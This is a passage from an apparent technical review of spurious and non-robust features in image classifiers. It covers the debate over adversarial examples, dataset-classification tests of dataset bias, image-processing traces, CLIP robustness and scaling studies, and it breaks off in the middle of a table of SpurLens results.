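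Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the new network copies features from the old one, but point out that the copied features must be useful or the copy would fail. For example, the first network might label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green. The new network would then learn to associate green with frogs, which helps on ordinary pictures. This reply seems right, and in the fixed-rule experiment the label depends only on the original class, so it carries no information about the first network and any copying must happen through the alterations.

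### Alterations that carry no useful pattern

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network also fools others. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to separately trained networks learning similar non-robust features. To test this, they trained five kinds of network on the fixed-rule set. The kinds that scored higher on ordinary pictures were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

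Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that do not transfer by altering each picture so that one network misclassified it while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still classified it correctly. The altered pictures fooled that network 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained network give the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples.

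Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of alteration. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples classified 23.7% of real test pictures correctly, compared with 2.5% for one trained on the non-transferring kind. The second network followed the rule on 75.9% of the pictures, so it had learned to recognise the visible objects and give them the wrong labels. Even the first network followed the rule more often (40.4%) than it gave the true label. Nakkiran allowed larger alterations than Ilyas and colleagues did, and when he measured their size another way, the network gave the true label slightly more often than it followed the rule (33.2% against 27.3%). Whether a network relies more on non-robust features than on visible ones therefore depends on the set-up.

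Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples in a dataset with no fragile pattern to learn. Each picture was entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A network that memorised the wrong labels became so irregular that tiny changes to the pictures reversed nearly all its answers, but a network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

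Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing faults such as overfitting therefore will not remove the vulnerability. Nakkiran's results are consistent with this claim. Models trained on his examples that did not transfer between models also did not learn to classify ordinary images, as Engstrom and colleagues' account of transfer predicts.

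His criticism of the definition is harder to answer. For every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real pictures and differs only on slightly altered ones, so by the formal definition every dataset has non-robust features. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, similarly combines a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one into a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formulas allow this, but note that such a combination could not explain the relabelling result. The alterations would reverse only its useless part, so a network trained on the altered pictures would fail on ordinary ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the definition alone.

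### How many adversarial examples use shared features

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimate how common each kind is. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different starting weights and compared the copies' average output before and after each alteration. They divided this difference by the typical difference in output between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the attack exploited a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. A score near 1 means that the copies classify the altered picture as a different kind of object.

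| Largest change to any pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, most successful attacks at the weakest level were bugs, while nearly all those at the strongest level changed features that the copies shared. The two kinds also respond differently to random crops, flips and colour changes. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time after these changes, but 85.7% of the non-transferring ones were then classified correctly.

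Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment and obtained 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. With non-transferring alterations, the scores fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. Both sides of the 2019 exchange have therefore had their main result confirmed. However, all the copies learned from the same dataset, so the score can distinguish a pattern in the data from a quirk of one network, but not whether that pattern belongs to the classes or comes from how the data happened to be collected.

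### Other ways of learning from the same pictures

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, propose a stricter test, which counts a feature as truly useful only if it helps several learning methods. They used ordinary training on labels and three methods that learn from pictures alone. Contrastive learning matches altered versions of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove added noise. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust sets with each method, then fitted a simple classifier to what the networks had learned. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary pictures.

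On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between methods, even when the networks had the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method.

This shows that the features are much less widely useful than the original results suggest, but it doesn't show that they fail to predict the label. The correlation E[y f(x)] depends on the data, not on how anyone trains a network. A method that never sees labels is unlikely to keep a faint pattern whose main value is in predicting them. Li and colleagues in effect use "useful" in a different sense, closer to what people expect of a real property of an object. A feature that helps all four methods could still be an accident of the dataset, as a green background behind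 every frog would be.

They also found that networks trained on robust sets did poorly against a stronger attack, and inferred that robust features alone may not make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues argue instead that such a network must still have learned non-robust features from the "robust" set, because in their tests most successful attacks on it at 8/255 changed features that its copies shared.

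### Small parts of visible patterns

Some imperceptible features may be fragments of things that people can see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish non-robust features that respond to small parts of a meaningful pattern, such as a cat's whiskers, from those that respond to unrelated artefacts in the dataset. They call the first kind "entangled" with robust features.

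They tested for entanglement by training networks on relabelled pictures, which should teach only non-robust features, and testing them on robust versions of the test pictures, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than guessing. After training with random labels, the networks scored between 21% and 23% on four robust versions of CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%. With the fixed rule, which pairs robust features with the wrong labels, they still scored between 11% and 14%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing scores 11%, the fixed-rule networks scored between 22% and 24%.

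The margins on CIFAR-10 are small, though the fixed rule makes them a conservative estimate. A more serious doubt is that robust sets still contain non-robust features, as Crawford and colleagues found. They attribute this to entanglement, but leftover artefacts unrelated to anything visible could also have raised the scores.

### Non-robust, high-frequency and dataset-specific

The dispute is easier to follow if we treat non-robust, high-frequency and dataset-specific as three separate properties of a feature. A dataset-specific feature stops predicting the label in data from other sources. All eight combinations can occur, as these illustrative cases show.

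| Predictor | Non-robust | High-frequency | Dataset-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint compression traces found only in one collection's real photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faint pixel pattern that an image generator leaves in everything it makes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blank margins one grey level brighter in one hospital's scans | Yes | No | Yes |
| Slight, smooth darkening that a disease causes in standardised scans | Yes | No | No |
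| Small, high-contrast copyright tag on one photographer's horse pictures | No | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow black and white stripes on a distant zebra | No | Yes | No |
| Green background behind the frogs in one collection | No | No | Yes |
| Broad outline of an elephant | No | No | No |

The answers depend on how large a change counts as small, where the high frequencies begin and which other sources one considers. The properties also overlap in practice. For example, adversarial training discourages non-robust features and makes networks less sensitive to high frequencies. But having one property is not enough evidence of having another. Filtering out high frequencies would leave the bright margins in place, and removing every non-robust feature would remove the sign of disease but keep the copyright tag.

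### Prediction on pictures from the same source

The relabelling experiment can't show whether a feature is specific to a dataset, because it tests the new network on pictures from the original source. In the checkerboard example, reversing every checkerboard with a two-level change and swapping the labels to match produces a training set statistically identical to the old one. A network trained on it could score almost perfectly on held-out pictures, so the checkerboard would count as a useful, non-robust feature. Yet the checkerboard predicts the label only because somebody put it there, and the network could only guess on pictures from anywhere else.

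Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a replication of CIFAR-10's test set. The network trained with the fixed rule scored 44% and the one trained with random labels scored 55%, so the features also predict labels for pictures outside the original test set. But the replication could contain any cue that the original collection procedure introduced.

A stronger test would use photographs of the same ten classes from an unrelated dataset. If accuracy stayed high, quirks in how CIFAR-10 was collected could not be the main explanation. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because a change in resolution or compression can also erase faint patterns that are real features of the classes.

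## Whether datasets that can be told apart are biased

Dataset classification means training a model to identify which dataset a picture comes from. Torralba and Efros introduced it in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset", and researchers have used it to test for dataset bias ever since. The argument is that if several datasets were unbiased samples of the same world, their pictures would follow the same distribution, and a classifier could only guess which dataset each one came from. Classifiers do much better than guessing, so by this argument at least one of the datasets must be biased.

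Researchers often also claim that the datasets differ in content (what the pictures show) and that this difference harms models trained on them. Neither claim follows from the argument, so each needs its own evidence.

### What a score above chance implies

Suppose a classifier sees equal numbers of held-out pictures from datasets A and B. It answers "A" for a share a of the pictures from A and a share b of those from B. Its accuracy is α = ½a + ½(1 − b), so

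a − b = 2α − 1

Both datasets should represent the same deployment distribution Q. The classifier would label some share q of the pictures in Q as "A", and it labels shares a and b of the two datasets that way. At least one of a and b must differ from q by at least half of a − b, which is α − ½, where α is the classifier's accuracy. At 80% accuracy, at least one dataset therefore has at least 30 percentage points too many or too few of the pictures that the classifier labels "A".

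This reasoning fails if the datasets have different purposes, since faithful samples from Boston and Indianapolis might also be easy to tell apart. The score also doesn't show which dataset is biased. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) acknowledge in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* that the method can only compare datasets, not assess one on its own. A low score doesn't prove that datasets are unbiased either, because two collections made in the same way may have the same faults.

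### From twelve datasets to three

Torralba and Efros trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 pictures from each of 12 datasets, using hand-designed features. It identified the right dataset for 39% of the test pictures, compared with 8% by guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures. It tended to confuse datasets of whole scenes with each other, and datasets of single objects with each other.

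Some of these differences reflect what each collection was for, so a repeat of the test used pictures cropped to a single car, taken from five datasets. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% by guessing. The cars that were easiest to match to their dataset suggest why. Caltech101 favoured side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

Liu and He repeated the experiment in 2024 with three much larger and more varied datasets. YFCC contains 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned pictures from the internet, and DataComp has a billion from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. After training on a million pictures from each, a modern convolutional network identified the source of 84.7% of held-out pictures, compared with 33% by guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty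 machine learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone. Networks could memorise which set each training picture came from when there were few enough pictures, but they scored only about 33% on held-out pictures. The high scores on the real datasets therefore reflect differences between the datasets, not memorisation.

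They also tried all 20 combinations of three datasets from a group of six. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four scored between 62.8% and 72.1%, and all included both DataComp and LAION. Both datasets come from Common Crawl, and their creators used the same model, CLIP, to select pictures that matched their captions. A classifier that compares only these two datasets would largely fail to detect a bias from this shared procedure.

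A network could even distinguish ImageNet's validation pictures from those of ImageNet-V2, the replication described earlier, with 81.8% accuracy after training on only 8,000 pictures from each. By the calculation above, at least one of the two datasets differs by about 32 percentage points from any distribution that both should represent. The result supports the basic argument, but it doesn't show whether the difference lies in what the pictures show or in something as minor as their compression.

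### Pictures reduced to outlines, captions and colours

To test whether their networks relied on faint traces of file processing, Liu and He altered both the training and test pictures. Accuracy was between 75.1% and 81.1% with changed colours, added noise or blurring, and 78.4% when they reduced the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels. They concluded that the networks used more than low-level traces. They also took a network trained to recognise the three datasets and tested whether its features could be used to sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A linear classifier on these features scored 27.7%, compared with 6.7% on the features of an untrained network. The network had learned something about objects, though far less than networks trained without labels by standard methods, which reached 68% or more.

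Zeng and colleagues looked for the differences more systematically. They converted the pictures from YFCC, CC and DataComp into forms that keep only some of the information, then trained a new classifier on each form. Their training was shorter than Liu and He's, so their accuracy on the original pictures was slightly lower.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original picture | 82.0% |
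| High frequencies only, in grey | 79.2% |
| Picture rebuilt from a compressed code | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Edges where brightness changes sharply | 71.0% |
| Low frequencies only, in grey | 70.4% |
| Map showing the kind of thing at each point | 69.8% |
| Computer-written caption, one paragraph | 66.1% |
| Computer-written caption, one sentence | 63.8% |
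| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| List of objects present | 52.4% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

The captions are the best evidence that the datasets differ in content. Captions contain no pixels, so a classifier trained on them can't detect compression or resizing directly. The differences also make sense given where the pictures came from. YFCC, which comes from Flickr, has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has many products on plain backgrounds.

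These conversions depend on other trained models, and Zeng and colleagues warn that the biases of those models may affect the results. A blurry picture may also produce simpler outlines and fewer recognised objects than a sharp one of the same scene, so even a drawing could retain some information about picture quality. The percentages also can't be read as shares of the total difference, because the cues partly overlap. In one run, boxes alone gave 61.5%, shuffled pixels alone gave 52.2%, and the two together gave 68.9%.

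### Traces of the original picture size

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that much of the accuracy comes from the size at which each dataset stores its pictures. The three datasets have different mixtures of sizes. Liu and He had reasoned that a network could not directly use size because it receives every picture at 224 by 224 pixels, but resizing leaves traces, as with the detectors of AI-generated images. A picture enlarged from 100 pixels looks smoother than one reduced from 640.

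Saleknia and Sabokrou took three kinds of network already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on 10,000 pictures from each dataset. They then generated 1,000 textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size at which DataComp pictures are the most common, and another 1,000 at 640 by 640, where CC pictures are. Although the textures contained no objects or scenes to recognise, the networks tended to assign them to the dataset that matched their size, but much less consistently for the large ones. They assigned between 746 and 831 of the small textures to DataComp, and between 493 and 571 of the large ones to CC.

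Two further experiments altered real pictures:

- **Two-step resizing.** The researchers first reduced or enlarged every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 by 224. This makes the resizing traces more alike. The accuracy of one network, ConvNeXt V2, fell from 84.2% to 70.9%, and the other two lost 13 and 18 points.
- **Residual images.** They resized each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, returned it to its original size and took the difference between the result and the original. ConvNeXt V2 scored 88.5% when trained on these differences alone, higher than on the original pictures.

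They also proposed a way to measure differences in content without training on dataset labels. DINOv2 is a network that learned, without labels, to represent altered versions of the same picture similarly, so its features should depend mainly on what the picture shows. They sorted pictures from YFCC, CC and DataComp into three clusters by these features, then matched each cluster to a dataset to maximize accuracy. The clusters agreed with the true datasets for only 47.0% of the pictures, while the same method agreed with the true categories for 81.8% of the pictures in CIFAR-10.

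To check whether clustering ignores resolution, researchers used software to increase the resolution of DataComp pictures without changing their content. They then tested whether different methods could distinguish the new versions from the originals.

| Method, using DINOv2 | YFCC, CC or DataComp | Original or increased resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Clustering without dataset labels | 47.0% | 50.0% |
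| Linear classifier trained on fixed features | 66.9% | 76.6% |
| Network partly retrained on dataset labels | 85.7% | 95.4% |

The linear classifier could find traces of resolution in the features, but clustering did not detect them. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that dataset classification greatly overstates differences in content. They add that removing one trace may only lead a network to use another, so a high score after any particular alteration can't prove that differences in content produced it.

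### Problems with the resizing explanation

The results on meaningless textures are good evidence that the networks can use traces of size, but they don't measure how much the networks rely on size when a picture also has content. The loss of real detail may account for part of the fall in accuracy after two-step resizing, because a 112-pixel version has a quarter as many pixels as a 224-pixel one. Accuracy after the resizing is still 70.9%, more than twice the chance level. The researchers concede that some traces of size survive, but the resizing should remove most of the difference in sharpness, because even a picture stored at 100 pixels has nearly enough detail to fill 112.

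Reducing pictures to 64 pixels should remove even more of that difference, but it lowered the accuracy of Liu and He's network by only about 6 points. They had trained it on a hundred times as many pictures per dataset, which may have helped it learn subtler differences in content.

Residual images don't isolate the effects of resizing either. Shrinking a picture removes its finest detail, so the difference between the shrunken and original versions still contains edges, lettering and parts of outlines. Zeng and colleagues reached 71.0% accuracy using edges alone. The procedure probably also makes the original size easier to detect. Enlarging a 100-pixel picture to 224 and shrinking it again loses almost nothing, so its residual is nearly blank, while a 2,000-pixel picture leaves a residual full of detail. This could explain why accuracy was higher on the residuals than on the originals.

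Clustering can miss real differences in content. Suppose two datasets each contain equal numbers of dogs and cars, but one shows only summer scenes and the other only winter ones. If dogs and cars differ more in the features than summer and winter do, two clusters will separate the dogs from the cars, and the clustering accuracy will be 50%, no better than chance, even though anyone could tell the datasets apart by season. Saleknia and Sabokrou partly addressed this by trying up to ten clusters, and agreement with the datasets stayed low, but ten clusters could still miss a difference spread thinly over many subjects. Their result of 47.0% is also clearly above 33%, and they found that the correctly clustered pictures had distinct themes, such as outdoor scenes in YFCC.

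Dataset classifiers that use only captions reach about 65% accuracy, which is probably a better guide to the difference in content than clustering. This measure is inexact because captions omit much of what a picture shows, and the captioning model may describe sharp and blurry pictures differently. The low human score is weaker evidence against a difference in content than it first appears, because a simple classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture scored 52.4%, more than the average person who saw the whole picture. People may be poor at learning how often hundreds of kinds of objects occur in three collections.

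The datasets therefore differ both in content and in how their pictures were processed, and no experiment has cleanly separated the two effects. The original conclusion holds in either case, because a dataset whose mixture of picture sizes and compression levels differs from Q's misrepresents Q, even if it shows the right subjects.

### Separable datasets and transfer between them

When a classifier can tell datasets apart with high accuracy, their distributions differ greatly. That does not by itself imply that models will fail, just as a large divergence in the error bound discussed earlier does not. Tommasi and colleagues found an example in two small collections, ETH80, which has pictures of toys, and MSRCORID, which has pictures of real objects. Their dataset classifier, using features from a neural network, hardly ever confused the two. They then trained car and cow classifiers on each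 collection. The table gives average precision.

| Test collection | Car, trained on same collection | Car, trained on the other | Cow, trained on same collection | Cow, trained on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH80 | 100.0 | 93.8 | 90.1 | 10.4 |
| MSRCORID | 99.7 | 90.9 | 97.7 | 5.3 |

The car classifiers worked almost as well on the other collection, while the cow classifiers failed. The dataset classifier could not have predicted this difference, because it gives one result for the pair of datasets rather than one for each class. The difference may have arisen because the network that supplied the features had learned to recognise cars but not cows. The small number of cow pictures is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

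Liu and He looked for harm in the larger datasets. These have no common set of labels, so they trained a network on each dataset to match altered versions of the same picture and measured each network's loss on all six. On every dataset, the network trained on it had the lowest loss. On YFCC, for example, the loss was 1.76 for its own network and between 1.94 and 2.33 for the others. The gap was much smaller on DataComp, where the loss was 1.77 for its own network and 1.79 for the one trained on LAION. The mismatch between datasets clearly affects this training task, but the losses don't measure how many more objects a model would misidentify in use.

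### When the source predicts the label

A dataset's signature, meaning whatever allows a classifier to recognise it, can become an unintended predictor when developers combine several sources and the source is correlated with the label. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, collected from two websites, A and B. A share s of the cats comes from A, and the same share of the dogs comes from B. From traces of resizing, a network can recognise the website 85% of the time, whichever animal the picture shows. It could then answer "cat" whenever the traces suggest A. This rule is right when the animal comes from its usual website and the network reads the traces correctly, or when both are the other way round:

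accuracy = 0.85s + 0.15(1 − s)

| Share of each animal from its usual website | Accuracy of dataset classification | Accuracy of the website rule on held-out pictures | Accuracy when all pictures come from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 85% | 64% | 50% |
| 90% | 85% | 78% | 50% |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 50% |

The websites are equally easy to tell apart in every row. In the first row, their signatures don't help predict the label, so a model gains nothing in training by using them. In the last row, the signatures predict the label well, but they can't help the model tell cats from dogs when both come from the same source. Dataset classification can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't use the cat and dog labels. Developers also need to know how the classes are divided among the sources.

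In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this effect by varying how strongly JPEG compression correlated with ImageNet labels. They assigned each class one of 22 compression settings. Each training picture received its class's setting with probability p, and otherwise a random one. As p rose, networks became more sensitive to compression and more accurate on test pictures compressed by the same rule. Once the correlation was strong, they became less accurate on the original test pictures. The networks' features also came to contain more information about resizing and the make of camera, even though only compression was correlated with the labels.

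The same kind of trace can help or hurt a finished model. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examined 47 networks that turn pictures into features for other tasks. For many of the networks trained on captioned pictures, a linear classifier could recover the level of compression, sharpening or resizing from the features more than 80% of the time. The researchers then classified test pictures by finding the training pictures with the most similar features. Accuracy rose when training pictures of the correct class had the same processing as the test picture, and fell when pictures of the other classes had it instead. The researchers built these training sets specially for each test picture, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not how often it does.

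Such correlations occur in ordinary datasets. In the captioned web pictures that Stojnić and colleagues examined, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. Networks trained on pictures selected to strengthen the links between topics and camera settings recognised objects less well than networks trained on a set with weaker links. Laboratory collections may have a similar problem within a single dataset. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) reports that the blank background patches described earlier are stronger predictors of the class in collections photographed under controlled conditions, such as COIL-100, than in pictures from the web. One likely reason is that photographers finish one object before starting the next, so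 each object has its own lighting and camera position.

In ordinary ImageNet, compression is only weakly linked to class. Stojnić and colleagues measured the link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and found a value of 0.047. In their controlled experiment, V was roughly equal to p, and weak correlations caused no noticeable loss of accuracy on the original pictures. Compression is therefore unlikely to reduce an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy much. The danger is far greater when the images for each label come from a different source, as in the COVID-19 detectors described earlier, because chest X-ray collections are also easy to tell apart. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reports near-perfect recognition of four of them, and *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) attributes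 such results mainly to brightness and texture, and little to anatomy.

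## Whether larger and broader training sets remove the problem

A training set can grow in size, with more examples from the same sources, or in breadth, with examples from new sources. Broader collections contain more bias-conflicting examples, such as cows on beaches, which increase the training loss of a model that relies on the background. Models trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images also lose less accuracy than earlier models under many distribution shifts. But more data doesn't weaken a correlation that every source shares, and a more capable model can detect fainter predictors.

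### Ten times as many pictures

In the cow and camel example, the background predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and the shape 90%. The best rule depends on the pictures where the two cues disagree. The table shows how many of these pictures to expect in a training set and in one ten times as large.

| | 10,000 pictures | 100,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Cues disagree | 1,400 | 14,000 |
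| Background is right | 950 | 9,500 |
| Shape is right | 450 | 4,500 |
| Share in which the background is right | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Typical sampling error of that share | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |

The best classifier follows the background in both cases. The larger set only makes that conclusion more certain.

A larger training set can still help when the intended feature always predicts the label but is hard to learn. Waterbirds has only 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, few enough for a network to memorise. With 560, memorising would be harder and the network would have more examples of what waterbirds have in common, even if the correlation between bird type and background stayed at 95%.

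A broader training set can weaken the correlation between background and label. Suppose the background predicts the label correctly in 95% of the original cow and camel pictures, and a share m of the training set comes from a new source where it does so only half the time. Over the whole set, the background is then right with probability 0.95(1 − m) + 0.50m. Once m exceeds one-ninth, this falls below the shape's 90%, and the best rule based on the two cues follows the shape.

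That calculation assumes that the model can't distinguish the sources, but networks often can. If m is 20%, the background is right 86% of the time overall, so a network that ignores the source does best by using shape, which is right 90% of the time. A network that distinguishes the sources can use the background for the original pictures and shape for the new ones, and scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 90% = 94%. This raises the held-out score but makes the network rely on the background again.

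### What made CLIP more robust

OpenAI trained the original CLIP to match 400 million pictures with their captions. It can classify pictures "zero-shot", without training on the task, by comparing each picture with a short description of each class. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) notes that most ImageNet models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a replication of the ImageNet test set, while CLIP lost about 6.

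Fang and colleagues used a measure that allows for the usual link between original and shifted accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted test − β(accuracy on original test)

A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the shifted test set minus β, the accuracy expected there of an ImageNet-trained model that matches it on the original test set. If ImageNet-trained models that score 75% on the original test set are expected to score 63% on the shifted one, a model that scores 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

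CLIP differed from earlier models in the number and source of its training images, its loss function, and its use of captions in training and text descriptions in testing. To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained some networks to match these images with their text and others to predict the class labels. On most tests with shifted data, both kinds had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to the original CLIP.

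A CLIP model trained on about 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC, the Flickr collection, scored 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on shifted tests. A comparison network was trained first on the pictures alone, then on class labels found by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% and 18.8%, with similar effective robustness. Models trained on YFCC were consistently more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

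Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Changing the text descriptions or the loss function also had little effect on robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse training distribution. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers use varied web images without labelling each one.

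The experiments give good evidence that the choice of pictures matters, but weaker evidence that diversity is the reason, since YFCC and ImageNet differ in many ways. The YFCC models were also much less accurate than the original CLIP. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Salaudeen and colleagues also showed that a model can have good average accuracy on a shifted test and still rely on unintended predictors.

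### A comparison of 194 vision-language models

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested directly for reliance on unintended predictors, which they call "bias". The study doesn't measure social stereotypes, although one of its cues is gender, and it doesn't compare any dataset with a population it should represent.

The researchers tested 194 public models zero-shot. The largest had 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable internal settings), and the training sets contained up to 12.8 billion examples. One test was the CelebA hair-colour task, with gender as the misleading cue. Another, UrbanCars, required the models to distinguish city cars from country cars in artificial pictures with two misleading cues, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. The table gives rank correlations across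 the models.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

On UrbanCars pictures, model size had a correlation of 0.52 with performance when both cues suggested the right car, but only 0.16 when both suggested the wrong one. For training-set size, the correlations with performance were almost equal, at 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models mainly become better at using context, which fits the concern that more capable models can rely more on an unintended predictor.

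Such correlations also reflect other differences between the models, so the researchers compared models that differed only in size. Larger models were more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. Their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average, though it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13. In one series of four models, it was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from smallest to largest.

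The 26 comparisons reuse models from only 11 groups. In all five groups trained on WebLI, a collection of 10 billion captioned pictures, the largest model did worse than the smallest. Among the other six groups, the largest model did better in four, equally well in one and worse in one. The average fall therefore depends heavily on WebLI and the models trained on it, and larger models aren't reliably better or worse on this test.

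CommonPool is a collection of unfiltered web pictures in four sizes, each roughly ten times the size of the one before, so the results for it show the effect of adding data. The figures are averages over several models.

| Training examples | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
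| 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

The last increase in training data raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 29 points but left it almost unchanged on UrbanCars. The models may differ in more than their data, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a larger training set can help with one unintended predictor and not another.

Sarridis and colleagues also stress the quality of the data. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. They attribute the gap to filtering alone, but that conclusion is too strong because the two averages include different architectures. DataComp-1B was filtered from the same web pool as CommonPool, and models trained on it averaged 62.0%, the same as models trained on the unfiltered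 billion-example version of CommonPool.

Research also links social bias in similar models to the contents of their training data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the perceived gender of people in a set of 400 million captioned pictures. How often each gender appeared with particular terms predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. They also cite two studies that found more social bias in a later set of two billion captioned pictures or in models trained on it.

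### Logos, lettering and people in pictures of fish

Many developers train only a small classifier on the features of a pretrained network, so one unintended predictor in those features can spread to many products. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, using 2,597 negative X-rays from the NIH and 535 X-rays from a public GitHub collection. All the positive X-rays came from the GitHub collection.

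The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH picture correctly but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative GitHub pictures. An analysis of which pixels made PubMedCLIP treat two pictures as similar pointed to lettering on the X-rays. Pretraining gave the new classifier features in which the lettering was prominent, but the link between source and diagnosis was already in the combined dataset, as in the COVID-19 studies described earlier.

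General-purpose networks had similar weaknesses. CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. When the researchers added a logo to every test picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two networks trained without captions, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the truck itself. But in pictures of people holding fish, they responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. On a class-balanced test set with a person in every picture, fish classifiers built on them lost 3.6 and 7.5 points.

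Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and lettering in the picture often helps. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the centre is usually visible in both. If this is right, more pictures of the same kind won't remove the problem, because the training task will keep rewarding the same features.

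### Street scenes without a fire hydrant

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, can also rely on an object's usual surroundings to detect it. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, found that Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as warehouses. The model also falsely detected hydrants seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

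To find such cues automatically, the researchers asked GPT-4 to suggest things that often appear near each kind of object. A detector then ranked pictures by how clearly they contained each suggested cue. The researchers took 50 or 100 pictures from each end of the ranking and asked the model being tested whether the object was present. For each object, they reported the cue with the largest gap between the two groups. The table gives averages for COCO, a collection of pictures of everyday scenes.

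| Model | Object recognised, with cue | Object recognised, without cue | Absent object reported, with cue | Absent object reported, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
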